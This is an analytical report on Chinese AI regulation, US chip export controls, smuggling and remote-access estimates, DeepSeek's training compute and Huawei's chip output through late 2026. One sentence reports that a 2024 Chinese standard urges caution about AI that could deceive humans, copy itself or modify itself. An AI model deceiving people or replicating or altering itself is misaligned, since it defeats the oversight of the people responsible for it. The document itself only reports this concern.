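China's labelling rules became much more specific in September 2025. A mandatory standard now prescribes the form of the visible label on AI-generated content and the machine-readable information that companies must embed in the file. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a compliance company, notes that it is the only mandatory standard among the four main ones for generative AI that took effect that year. The burden falls on the service that produces the content, and the standard does not regulate how developers train their models.

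The newest rules cover services that imitate humans, such as artificial friends and romantic partners. The CAC was still planning them in late 2025, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's newsletter *China TMT* (2025). They took effect on 15 July 2026. Chambers says companion services must undergo a safety assessment when they reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users, and that app stores check compliance before listing a service. Shortly before the deadline, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike agents that users could customise.

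Criminal law applies to these services too. Chambers cites the prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, over pornographic content its AI generated. Prosecution of its founder is a far more serious threat to a small company than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

### What the rules left alone

No clause in the three regulations or the 2024 technical document limits the number of parameters in a model, the compute used to train it or the number of chips in a cluster. The main requirements of the 2025 standard don't either. Nor do any of these texts require a company to ask permission before it starts a training run. In the autumn of 2023, a Chinese company with enough chips could have trained a GPT-4-class model and used it internally without filing it under the Measures, although ordinary laws on personal data and copyright would still have applied. (Beijing's later limits on buying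 Nvidia chips are a separate matter.)

The 2024 document does mention dangers that might grow with a model's abilities. It tells providers to be cautious about AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. But this instruction is general, with no test or pass mark, whereas the document sets minimum numbers of keywords and questions for political risks.

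The Measures add no limit on foreign ownership of AI companies. Article 23 requires foreign investors in generative AI services to follow existing foreign investment laws, so any limit would have to come from those laws. None of the texts restricts researchers' travel, so a travel ban would need another legal basis or have to rely on informal pressure.

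## Did China's own rules slow its model-building?

China's rules delayed the public release of its first chatbots by up to five and a half months in 2023 and have added work to every public model since. There is little evidence that the rules reduced the training of frontier models. A company can keep training its next model at full speed while it waits months for permission to launch a chatbot or pays extra to make the chatbot acceptable.

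### Ernie Bot's 24-week wait

Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, unveiled the chatbot Ernie Bot in Beijing on 16 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Investors had expected more, and Baidu lost about $3 billion of its market value (Taylor, 2023, *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut*). Only invited users could try the chatbot until Baidu opened it to everyone on 31 August, 24 weeks after the unveiling.

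Li explained the wait to investors in May, in Baidu's *BIDU Q1 2023 Earnings Call* (2023). He said that any new technology product needed government review and approval before large-scale deployment, and that Baidu had already applied. The generative AI rules were still a draft then, and the 2022 registry rule let companies file after launch, so Baidu was following a stricter standard than the registry rule required. On 22 August, a week after the final rules took effect, Li was "still waiting for the green light", according to Baidu's *BIDU Q2 2023 Earnings Call* (2023). Baidu was approved within days, in a first batch of eight organisations. *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models* (Fan, 2023) lists them as Baidu, ByteDance, two research institutes, and four start-ups and AI specialists (Baichuan, MiniMax, SenseTime and Zhipu AI).

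The government probably didn't cause all 24 weeks of the delay. Baidu was still preparing the system for a large audience, and Li said in August that the latest version could handle more than 30 times as many queries per second as the one from March. Fortune (2023) reported that Ernie Bot passed a million users on the day it opened, and the March version might not have coped with that many. Part of the delay was also a one-off. Baidu applied at least three months before the rules took effect and got its approval about two weeks after, so it seems to have spent most of the wait for approval waiting for officials to finish writing the rules.

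Baidu kept building models while the public version of Ernie Bot was on hold. It unveiled a better one, ERNIE 3.5, in the second quarter, and more business customers connected to Ernie Bot. The main loss was probably public feedback. Li had told investors in May that a larger audience would let Baidu improve the model quickly, and OpenAI had been learning from the public since November 2022. Nobody has measured how much those months of feedback would have helped. Baidu at least didn't lose its customers to OpenAI, which didn't offer its services in China, and Baidu's Chinese rivals were waiting too.

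*Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, a commentary from the Berlin think tank MERICS, attributes China's late start in large language models to heavy regulation. Regulation is a reasonable explanation for the lack of public chatbots before August 2023, but a poor one for the state of the underlying models. *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding 2024) notes that Chinese laboratories developed and released more than 100 large language models in the first half of 2023, before the government approved the first batch.

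### What it cost to pass

The most detailed account of the approval process comes from a *Financial Times* report of July 2024, which Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes at length. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that a CAC team carried out the audit in a conference room at the company's office. The company failed the first time. The reason wasn't clear, so its staff asked people at other companies what they had done, guessed at the problem and adjusted the model. The company passed on the second attempt, but the process took months.

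ByteDance, Alibaba and the start-ups Moonshot and 01.AI also had to undergo official testing. The Decoder reported that officials asked the models a long series of questions, many about politics and Xi Jinping, and examined training data and safety procedures. The standards published that February let companies assess themselves, so the official testing was an additional requirement. One anonymous employee's account suggests that meeting the published pass marks was not always enough, though a single account can't establish how long approval usually took.

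None of these companies has said how much it spent on compliance. As an illustration, a developer that employed 50 people on it at $100,000 each would spend $5 million a year. That is about 4% of the roughly $130 million that a training run like GPT-4's would have cost at 2022 list prices, but more than twice the cost of a GPT-3 run. Such an expense would be minor for a company at the frontier but serious for a start-up with a small model.

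Li seemed to see it that way. He told investors in May 2023 that early regulation would "raise the bar to entry" and that Baidu was well placed for it. He had reason to speak well of a regulator that was reviewing his product, but his reasoning was sound, since Baidu had run a censored search engine for more than 20 years. Even so, three start-ups won approval in the first batch.

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) cites China's registration process as an example of how strict central regulation can slow innovation, because the government had registered only 546 AI models by March 2024, about 70 of them large language models. But we can't tell from those numbers how many models companies would have released without registration. Seventy is also a lot, given that the United States had perhaps half a dozen serious developers at the time and Li thought China needed only two or three really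 good models.

Others argue that the rules imposed little burden and became predictable. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) sums up the Chinese experience in its subheading: "Beijing regulated AI—and then Chinese AI companies took off." *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (Triolo and Schaefer, 2024) found that the "regulatory churn" had settled by June 2024, after the CAC approved more than 40 large language models in six months. MERICS blames the rules for the late start but finds that many Chinese models are competitive on global leaderboards.

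This shows that Chinese companies could survive the rules, but they might have taken off sooner without them. "Predictable" also overstates how clear the rules were in the early period, when the Hangzhou company had to ask its competitors why it had failed. The burden is still heavier than in the United States. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment says in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* that OpenAI and Alibaba face quite different legal requirements for testing before release. The article describes Chinese regulation as another layer of constraint on an industry whose main concern is chips.

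### Did the campaign against the platforms scare off investors?

The campaign of 2020 to 2022 could have done more damage than the chatbot rules, because it came before ChatGPT and hit companies that were developing large models, including Alibaba. *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, summarises the best evidence on investment, a study of the antitrust guidelines for online platforms that China introduced in February 2021. The study took 41 industries in which companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had been heavily involved and compared them with 127 others from 2020 to 2022. After the guidelines, the number of investments per month in the 41 industries fell by 22.66% relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell by 17.37%. Most of the drop in investment was in early-stage funding.

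The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected industries from the change in the affected ones. This removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a lockdown. But if investors moved money from the affected industries to the unaffected ones, the method counts that money twice, as a loss to one group and a gain to the other, and exaggerates the damage to the economy as a whole.

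Some investors apparently moved their money from internet businesses to semiconductors, robotics and business software. Venture investment in China reached a record $131 billion in 2021, according to the South China Morning Post's *China venture funding hits record US$131 billion despite crackdown*. In a DigiChina forum (2023), Rogier Creemers of Leiden University cited the record year as a reason not to call the campaign a "tech crackdown". Another contributor thought that large platforms such as Alibaba and Baidu had responded by investing more in chip design and AI, which the government considered more useful than shopping and games. But an analyst from the research firm Rhodium Group noted that growth in new hiring at the top platform companies was down 50% year on year in December 2021.

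The Diplomat gives much bleaker figures, linking the expansion of regulation to a collapse in new start-ups, from more than 51,000 in 2018 to a projected 260 in 2024, and in fundraising by yuan-denominated venture funds, from $125 billion in 2017 to $5.38 billion in 2024. Fundraising peaked three years before the campaign began, so the campaign can't be the whole cause.

Money did reach the companies training language models. Triolo and Schaefer count 26 generative AI start-ups that received significant investments in 2023, and investors valued Baichuan, MiniMax and Zhipu AI at $1.5–2 billion each. Alibaba, despite its fine, acquired stakes in all three and put $800 million into Moonshot. Chinese venture capitalists were still cautious, but largely because an earlier generation of AI companies had disappointed them. Those companies specialised in facial recognition, earned little, and ended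 up on a US trade blacklist for allegedly helping the police target the Uyghur minority.

### Several causes at once

A simple comparison of Chinese models before and after the generative AI rules took effect in August 2023 would mix up the rules' effects with those of other events, and there is no comparable case without the rules to use as a control. The United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, and ChatGPT appeared the next month. China's economy was already weak when the rules took effect, and youth unemployment had reached 21.3% that June.

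The chatbot rules can't explain why no Chinese company had an equivalent ready when OpenAI released GPT-4, because they took effect five months after the release, and OpenAI had finished training the model even earlier. The earlier campaign could be part of the reason. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of the ten largest Chinese models multiplied by 2.9 each year from late 2021, compared with 4.8 elsewhere. At those rates, the ratio between them grows by about two-thirds every year. The slower trend began during the campaign, before the chip controls and the chatbot rules. However, Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the whole period, so these rates can't show whether growth slowed further when the rules took effect, and its coverage of Chinese models may be less complete.

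The generative AI rules apply when a company offers a service to the public, while a shortage of chips affects training as well. If the rules were the main obstacle, Chinese companies should have had powerful models in private use that they couldn't release, and no such model is known from 2023. The rules could still have reduced training indirectly by making future sales less certain, but developers could sell to businesses in the meantime. Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) reported that services for businesses faced less government scrutiny.

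People in the industry mostly blame limited access to chips. Alibaba's co-founder Joe Tsai said in April 2024 that Chinese companies were two years behind their American rivals, and named access to advanced hardware as a main factor. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that Lin Junyang, who worked on Alibaba's models, later said that serving customers took up most of his company's computing power and left little for risky research. Executives in China can criticize Washington far more safely than Beijing, so such statements probably understate the effect of the rules. But spending figures support their explanation. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and no plausible estimate of compliance costs comes close to that difference.

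The chip controls may not have mattered much in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment judges that their early effect was modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the controls. The companies' own caution about very large training runs, which Ding had already identified, therefore remains a serious explanation for China's position in early 2023.

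### Does Beijing tighten control when it feels strong?

The rules depend partly on how well Chinese AI is doing, which makes their effects even harder to isolate. In July 2025, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that Chinese policy moves in cycles, in which leaders relax control and treat technology as a source of growth when they think the country is technologically behind, then reassert control when they feel strong. Economic growth has a similar effect, since a government with healthy growth can risk upsetting its companies.

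| Period | How Beijing saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Campaign against platforms, first rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules, more support |
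| Since early 2025 | At the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Mixed, with signs of tightening |

Singer and Sheehan say that the last period is the first in which growth and technological confidence have pushed policy in different directions. The first row of the table does not fit that claim well, since growth was strong while China still saw itself as catching up. Policy was permissive in those years, which suggests that technological confidence matters more than growth.

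The softening of the 2023 draft fits the theory fairly well. But the CAC's April text was very strict even though China was already behind and its economy was struggling, which contradicts the theory. Singer and Sheehan attribute this to habit, saying the regulator followed its usual approach until it met resistance. The July text was much easier to comply with, as they would predict. However, a regulator that asks for comments and receives detailed objections might make the same revisions at any point in the cycle, and the political demands on chatbots barely changed.

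DeepSeek, a start-up linked to a Chinese hedge fund, provided a second test of whether China's rules slowed model-building when it released R1 in early 2025. Authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's managers, and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. The government also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. New labelling rules followed in March.

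This looks like the predicted tightening, though the labelling rules extended an existing requirement, and the national standard that took effect that November dropped several of the older demands on developers. Unlike the chatbot rules, the measures around DeepSeek were meant to keep people and knowledge inside China, which a government might do because it feels strong or because it fears losing an asset to a rival. The same is true of the later action over Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company. Meta bought Manus for $2 billion in December 2025, and Chinese regulators ordered the deal unwound the following April. War on the Rocks describes this as the first time Beijing had used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a completed acquisition.

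Such controls could affect model-building more than the content rules did, because they restrict who may fund a laboratory and where its researchers may go. They might help by keeping teams together, or hurt by cutting them off from foreign money and colleagues. DeepSeek has since moved closer to the state, holding talks in 2026 to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by a government-backed fund. *War on the Rocks*, however, attributes this move mainly to DeepSeek's need for computing power.

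### Building models and spreading them

Ding thinks people arguing over who builds the best model miss China's real weakness. He separates the ability to produce breakthroughs from the ability to spread them through an economy, which he calls diffusion. His historical example is the United States between 1870 and 1914, which was better than Britain or Germany at putting machine tools to use in almost every branch of industry. Its economy grew faster than theirs, even though it did not dominate the most important inventions in electricity and chemicals.

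Ding finds China well behind by this measure. China ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. AI services mostly reach businesses through cloud computing, which more than 85% of American firms used in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. China also had fewer than half as many AI practitioners as the United States. Some of the evidence is old, and Ding acknowledges that adoption was slow elsewhere too. In a 2024 survey, only 7% of Americans said they used ChatGPT daily.

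Ding blames government control for part of the gap. Strict censorship suits a search engine better than a system that will write about anything a user asks, and he expects it to hinder the spread of generative AI. But he is mainly concerned with how businesses use AI, where the chatbot rules apply least. Older policies probably matter more. Requirements to store data in China and the blocking of foreign websites made it harder for small firms to use foreign cloud services, and large state-owned companies hesitated to put their data in any provider's cloud.

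Businesses have been signing up anyway. Baidu claimed 85,000 corporate users in April 2024 and Alibaba claimed 90,000 a month later, although a company with an account may hardly use it. After R1, state-owned companies and local governments rushed to install DeepSeek's open-weight models. Singer and Sheehan think political incentives drove part of the rush, because provincial officials wanted to attract investment and show their superiors that they were competent.

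## How did limits on chips change what China could train?

US export controls made computing power scarcer for Chinese developers from October 2022, but Chinese models still moved much closer to American ones. Until November 2026, Chinese companies always had a legal way to use good Nvidia chips, first by buying versions that Nvidia had redesigned for China and later by renting chips in data centres abroad. Smugglers supplied more. In 2025 the Chinese government also began keeping Nvidia's chips out, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic makers.

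### Two limits, then one

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to sell China any chip that reached limits on both computing speed and the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips (600 gigabytes a second). Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both. The rule also restricted the machines that make advanced chips, and the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised those restrictions a year later.

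The export controls covered only chips that reached the limits on both computing speed and connection speed, so Nvidia needed to bring its chips below only one of them. It slowed the A100's and H100's connections to other chips to 400 gigabytes a second, left their computing speed almost unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

The bureau dropped the connection test in October 2023 and kept the arithmetic test. That test uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The controls cover chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). They also cover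 chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if that performance is packed into a small area, so a manufacturer can't get round the limit by selling the same power as several smaller chips.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which had only about 15% of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200, but very fast memory. Running a finished model depends heavily on how quickly the chip can read the weights from memory, and the new rule didn't measure memory speed. The H20 was a poor chip for training but arguably better than an H100 for answering users.

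The table shows what Chinese companies bought legally, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which takes most of its sales figures from Epoch AI. The TPP figures are approximate.

| Chip | Legal sales ended | What Nvidia reduced | TPP | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | Nothing | 5,000 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | Connections | 5,000 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
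| H800 | October 2023 | Connections | 15,800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | Arithmetic | 2,400 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

In the year after the first rule, Chinese companies bought about two and a half times as much computing power in A800s and H800s as they had in A100s over the previous two years. The rule clearly didn't cut off the supply, though companies might have bought even more without it, since ChatGPT had raised demand.

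### What DeepSeek did with the H800

DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek published in December 2024, is the best-documented example of what Chinese engineers could do with these chips. It is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion of them. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

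DeepSeek V3 used ten times GPT-3's training compute, but only a third of the GPT-4-class threshold and about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Abu Dhabi had used slightly more for Falcon-180B in 2023. Willison wrote in *DeepSeek v3* that V3's test scores were comparable to those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best American models of 2024. Training compute had become a much poorer guide to a model's ability than it was in 2020.

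Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. Those chips were less than 2% of the H800s that Chinese companies had bought legally. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours for a similar amount of text, 11 times as many. But Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, which is also about 11 times as many as V3 uses, so DeepSeek's saving came almost entirely from the design of the model. Per hour, each of its H800s did about as much useful arithmetic as one of Meta's unrestricted H100s, partly because DeepSeek did much of the training with less precise 8-bit numbers. The H800 was deliberately designed with slower connections, but these seem to have added more engineering work than training time. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that only three to five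 other laboratories had tuned their software this well.

DeepSeek put the cost of its final training run at $5.6 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure excludes salaries, the cost of buying the chips and, as DeepSeek states in its paper, earlier research and experiments. heise online's *DeepSeek* reports that the research company SemiAnalysis considers the $5.6 million a small part of the total bill. In Cottier's examples, a whole project used two to five times as much compute as the final run, which would put DeepSeek's compute bill at $11 million to $28 million, excluding salaries.

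The $5.6 million is best compared with the cost of other final training runs, such as GPT-4's, which Stanford HAI estimates at $78 million. Many people instead compared it with the entire budgets of American laboratories. After DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025, a sell-off cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion in one day.

### Washington reopens the door and Beijing closes it

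The US government changed its policy several times over the next year. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, and in July it lifted the restriction. In May 2025 the Trump administration also announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. According to TechSpot, that rule would have treated leasing restricted chips to Chinese customers overseas as a violation.

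In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went much further. Officials would now consider each application to export the H200 on its merits, instead of refusing by default. The H200 has more than three times the TPP at which the 2023 controls begin. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* points out that American companies still trained frontier models on chips of the H200's generation, which made up over 70% of the computing performance of xAI's Colossus in June 2025. To get a licence, exporters had to certify that there was enough supply for American buyers, have the chips tested in the United States and guard against remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

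The Chinese government restricted imports of H20s after the United States allowed their sale again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In May 2026, Semafor reported that China had banned imports of some Nvidia chips, and linked the ban to China's determination to make its own advanced semiconductors. Officials urged companies to use domestic chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China, although it held some US licences.

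Beijing wanted to give Chinese chipmakers customers, and it didn't want its AI companies to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off. The three-month interruption in H20 sales had just shown how easily that could happen. But the policy deprived China of a lot of computing power. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong were equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, more than all the foreign AI chips China had bought legally since 2020 (about 460,000). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

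The import limits mostly hurt the laboratories. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, that computing shortages had repeatedly slowed their research over the previous year. The limits were probably tolerable only because the companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad.

### Where China's computing power came from

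No government publishes how many AI chips Chinese companies can use, so researchers estimate the number from sales, court cases and data centres. ChinaTalk's estimate from spring 2026 is the most detailed. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals, and the shares are calculated from the central estimates.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
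| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need to train models and serve users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors didn't share their results until both had finished, but each had to guess so much that the agreement could be a coincidence.

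By autumn 2026, estimates of remote access were lower. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, put it at 24% of China's supply and smuggled chips at 22%. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, an advisory firm, estimated that overseas data centres supplied about 30%. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cut its own figure to about a fifth, but estimated that rented chips made up a third of the computing power China could use to train its most advanced models, because they were newer and stood in larger clusters.

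The spring article had doubted that rented chips were much use for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. This was probably a mistake, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, and a delay of a fraction of a second between Malaysia and Beijing matters little. The Wall Street Journal reports that many laboratories trained their models in Malaysia and Indonesia.

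Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which came to nearly 300,000, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The largest case is an American indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

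### How far behind were the models?

*China’s AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that across dozens of tests in 2026, the best Chinese models scored about as well as American models had six and a half months earlier. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), which summarizes other people's research, adds results from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies.

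| Date | Source | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Ding | Time Chinese laboratories needed to match GPT-3 | 18–24 months |
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, Alibaba | An executive's judgement | 2 years |
| December 2024 | Willison | DeepSeek-V3's scores against Claude 3.5 Sonnet's | 2–6 months |
| February 2025 | Heffernan | Arena votes | 5 points |
| March 2026 | Heffernan | Arena votes | 39 points |
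| Autumn 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

(The range for December 2024 depends on whether one counts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release in June or its update in October.)

A 39-point gap on Arena means that people would prefer the American model's reply about 56% of the time. This doesn't convert into a lag in months, and voters may not notice differences that matter in harder work. A joint American and British assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models of 2026, well behind the newest American models at cyberattack and defence. Still, China's lag had shrunk from about two years to roughly six months while the controls were mostly getting tighter.

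The controls may still have had an effect. Much of the original lag came from Chinese companies' reluctance to pay for very large models, and ChatGPT ended that reluctance. Without the controls, they might then have caught up completely. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which should give it a lead of about 13 months. It attributes the difference between 13 months and six and a half to distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. China's embassy has called accusations that Moonshot did this entirely unfounded.

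The 13-month figure relies on the assumption that the combined effect of more chips and better methods grows about 13-fold a year, fast enough to make up a 16-fold advantage in 13 months. If progress is slower, the advantage should be worth more than 13 months, and Chinese developers must have made up even more of it through distillation, better methods or uncounted chips.

### The rule of November 2026

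Kimi K3 drew Washington's attention to remote access to chips. By August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy these chips for their own use anywhere in the world. But the Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology.

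The bureau reversed this position on 16 November 2026. Its new rule, which took effect three days later, measures how much computing power a data centre makes available to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Above 12 million TPP, anyone supplying the data centre with advanced chips needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one. The limit equals about 760 H100s, which at 40% of their peak speed would perform

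(12 × 10^6 ÷ 16) × 10^12 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations a second.

At that rate, training DeepSeek-V3 would take about four months and training GPT-4 just over two years. The rule therefore still lets a Chinese company rent enough chips to train a good model by 2024 standards, but not one on the scale of today's frontier models.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. Data centres that exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. A Chinese company can't avoid the limit by paying a foreign company to train the model, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). To make smuggling harder, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

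The BIS rule on remote access to chips still has gaps. ChinaTalk notes that it doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were already looking for ways to rent chips through local firms in the United States and Europe with no obvious ties to China.

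The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had backed a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

Enforcement of the rule may depend on politics. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, under pressure from Trump according to ChinaTalk, which now doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group considers a middle path between strict enforcement and bargaining with Beijing more likely than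 either.

### The first effects

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that a future generation of its Hunyuan models could take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. ChinaTalk estimated in the spring that all 470,000 chips T-Head had sold were together equivalent to only about 70,500 H100s.

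Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, is in a weaker position. According to an analysis in the Hindustan Times, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot have no profitable business to fall back on and must keep releasing new models to raise money. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stocks of Nvidia chips and will be first in line for the best Chinese ones. In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced model, in early 2027. Z.ai's head, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long", but the company may now need more time.

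Lenders and suppliers reacted within days. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and at least two companies that build Nvidia servers suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia.

The rule did not cause every shortage. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July and limited use of its models again in October, before the rule existed. Executives also have an incentive to blame Washington for delays they might have had anyway.

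Losing future growth may matter more than losing chips already in use. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected the computing power that Chinese companies could rent abroad to rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule, if enforced, would add about six months to the American lead.

### Can Huawei fill the gap?

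Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. If each performed as well as its earlier Ascend 910C, they would be worth about 576,000 H100s. In a paper for the Hudson Institute, David Feith, a supporter of the controls, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which is that Huawei's 2026 output would equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's much newer B300 chips, or 1–2% of American production. Counting a B300 as two and a half H100s, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. By either estimate, Huawei's output for the year was smaller than the stock of H200s that Beijing was keeping in Hong Kong.

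Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips and can rival a 72-chip Nvidia system on some measures, according to Wang at Hutong Research. But each system costs about $8 million and uses chips that are already scarce.

Manufacturing is the main obstacle. Huawei's chips come from SMIC, a state-backed manufacturer that can't buy the most advanced lithography machines and is running at 98% of capacity. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory. The Chinese company CXMT has started making a type that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) also identifies lithography and memory as the hardest bottlenecks.

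UBS, a bank, forecasts that domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Their share can rise even if they make no more chips, because Nvidia has left the market. If the American and Chinese governments stopped every shipment of foreign chips, the share would reach 100%, but Chinese laboratories would have fewer chips than before.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

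Critics of the controls, including Huang, argue that China should stay dependent on American technology, and that cutting it off creates a competitor. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* makes a version of this case, finding that Chinese chip development has sped up as the controls tightened, and that scarcity probably encouraged the efficient methods that Chinese laboratories now publish. DeepSeek-V3 is a good example of scarcity encouraging efficiency. The link between the controls and faster chip development is a correlation, and Beijing had made semiconductors a priority years before 2022.

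The controls probably helped Huawei find customers. Over 90% of the Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and Chinese developers still say they prefer Nvidia. Companies free to buy Nvidia chips would have had little reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's share of the Chinese market roughly doubled to a fifth between 2023 and 2025.

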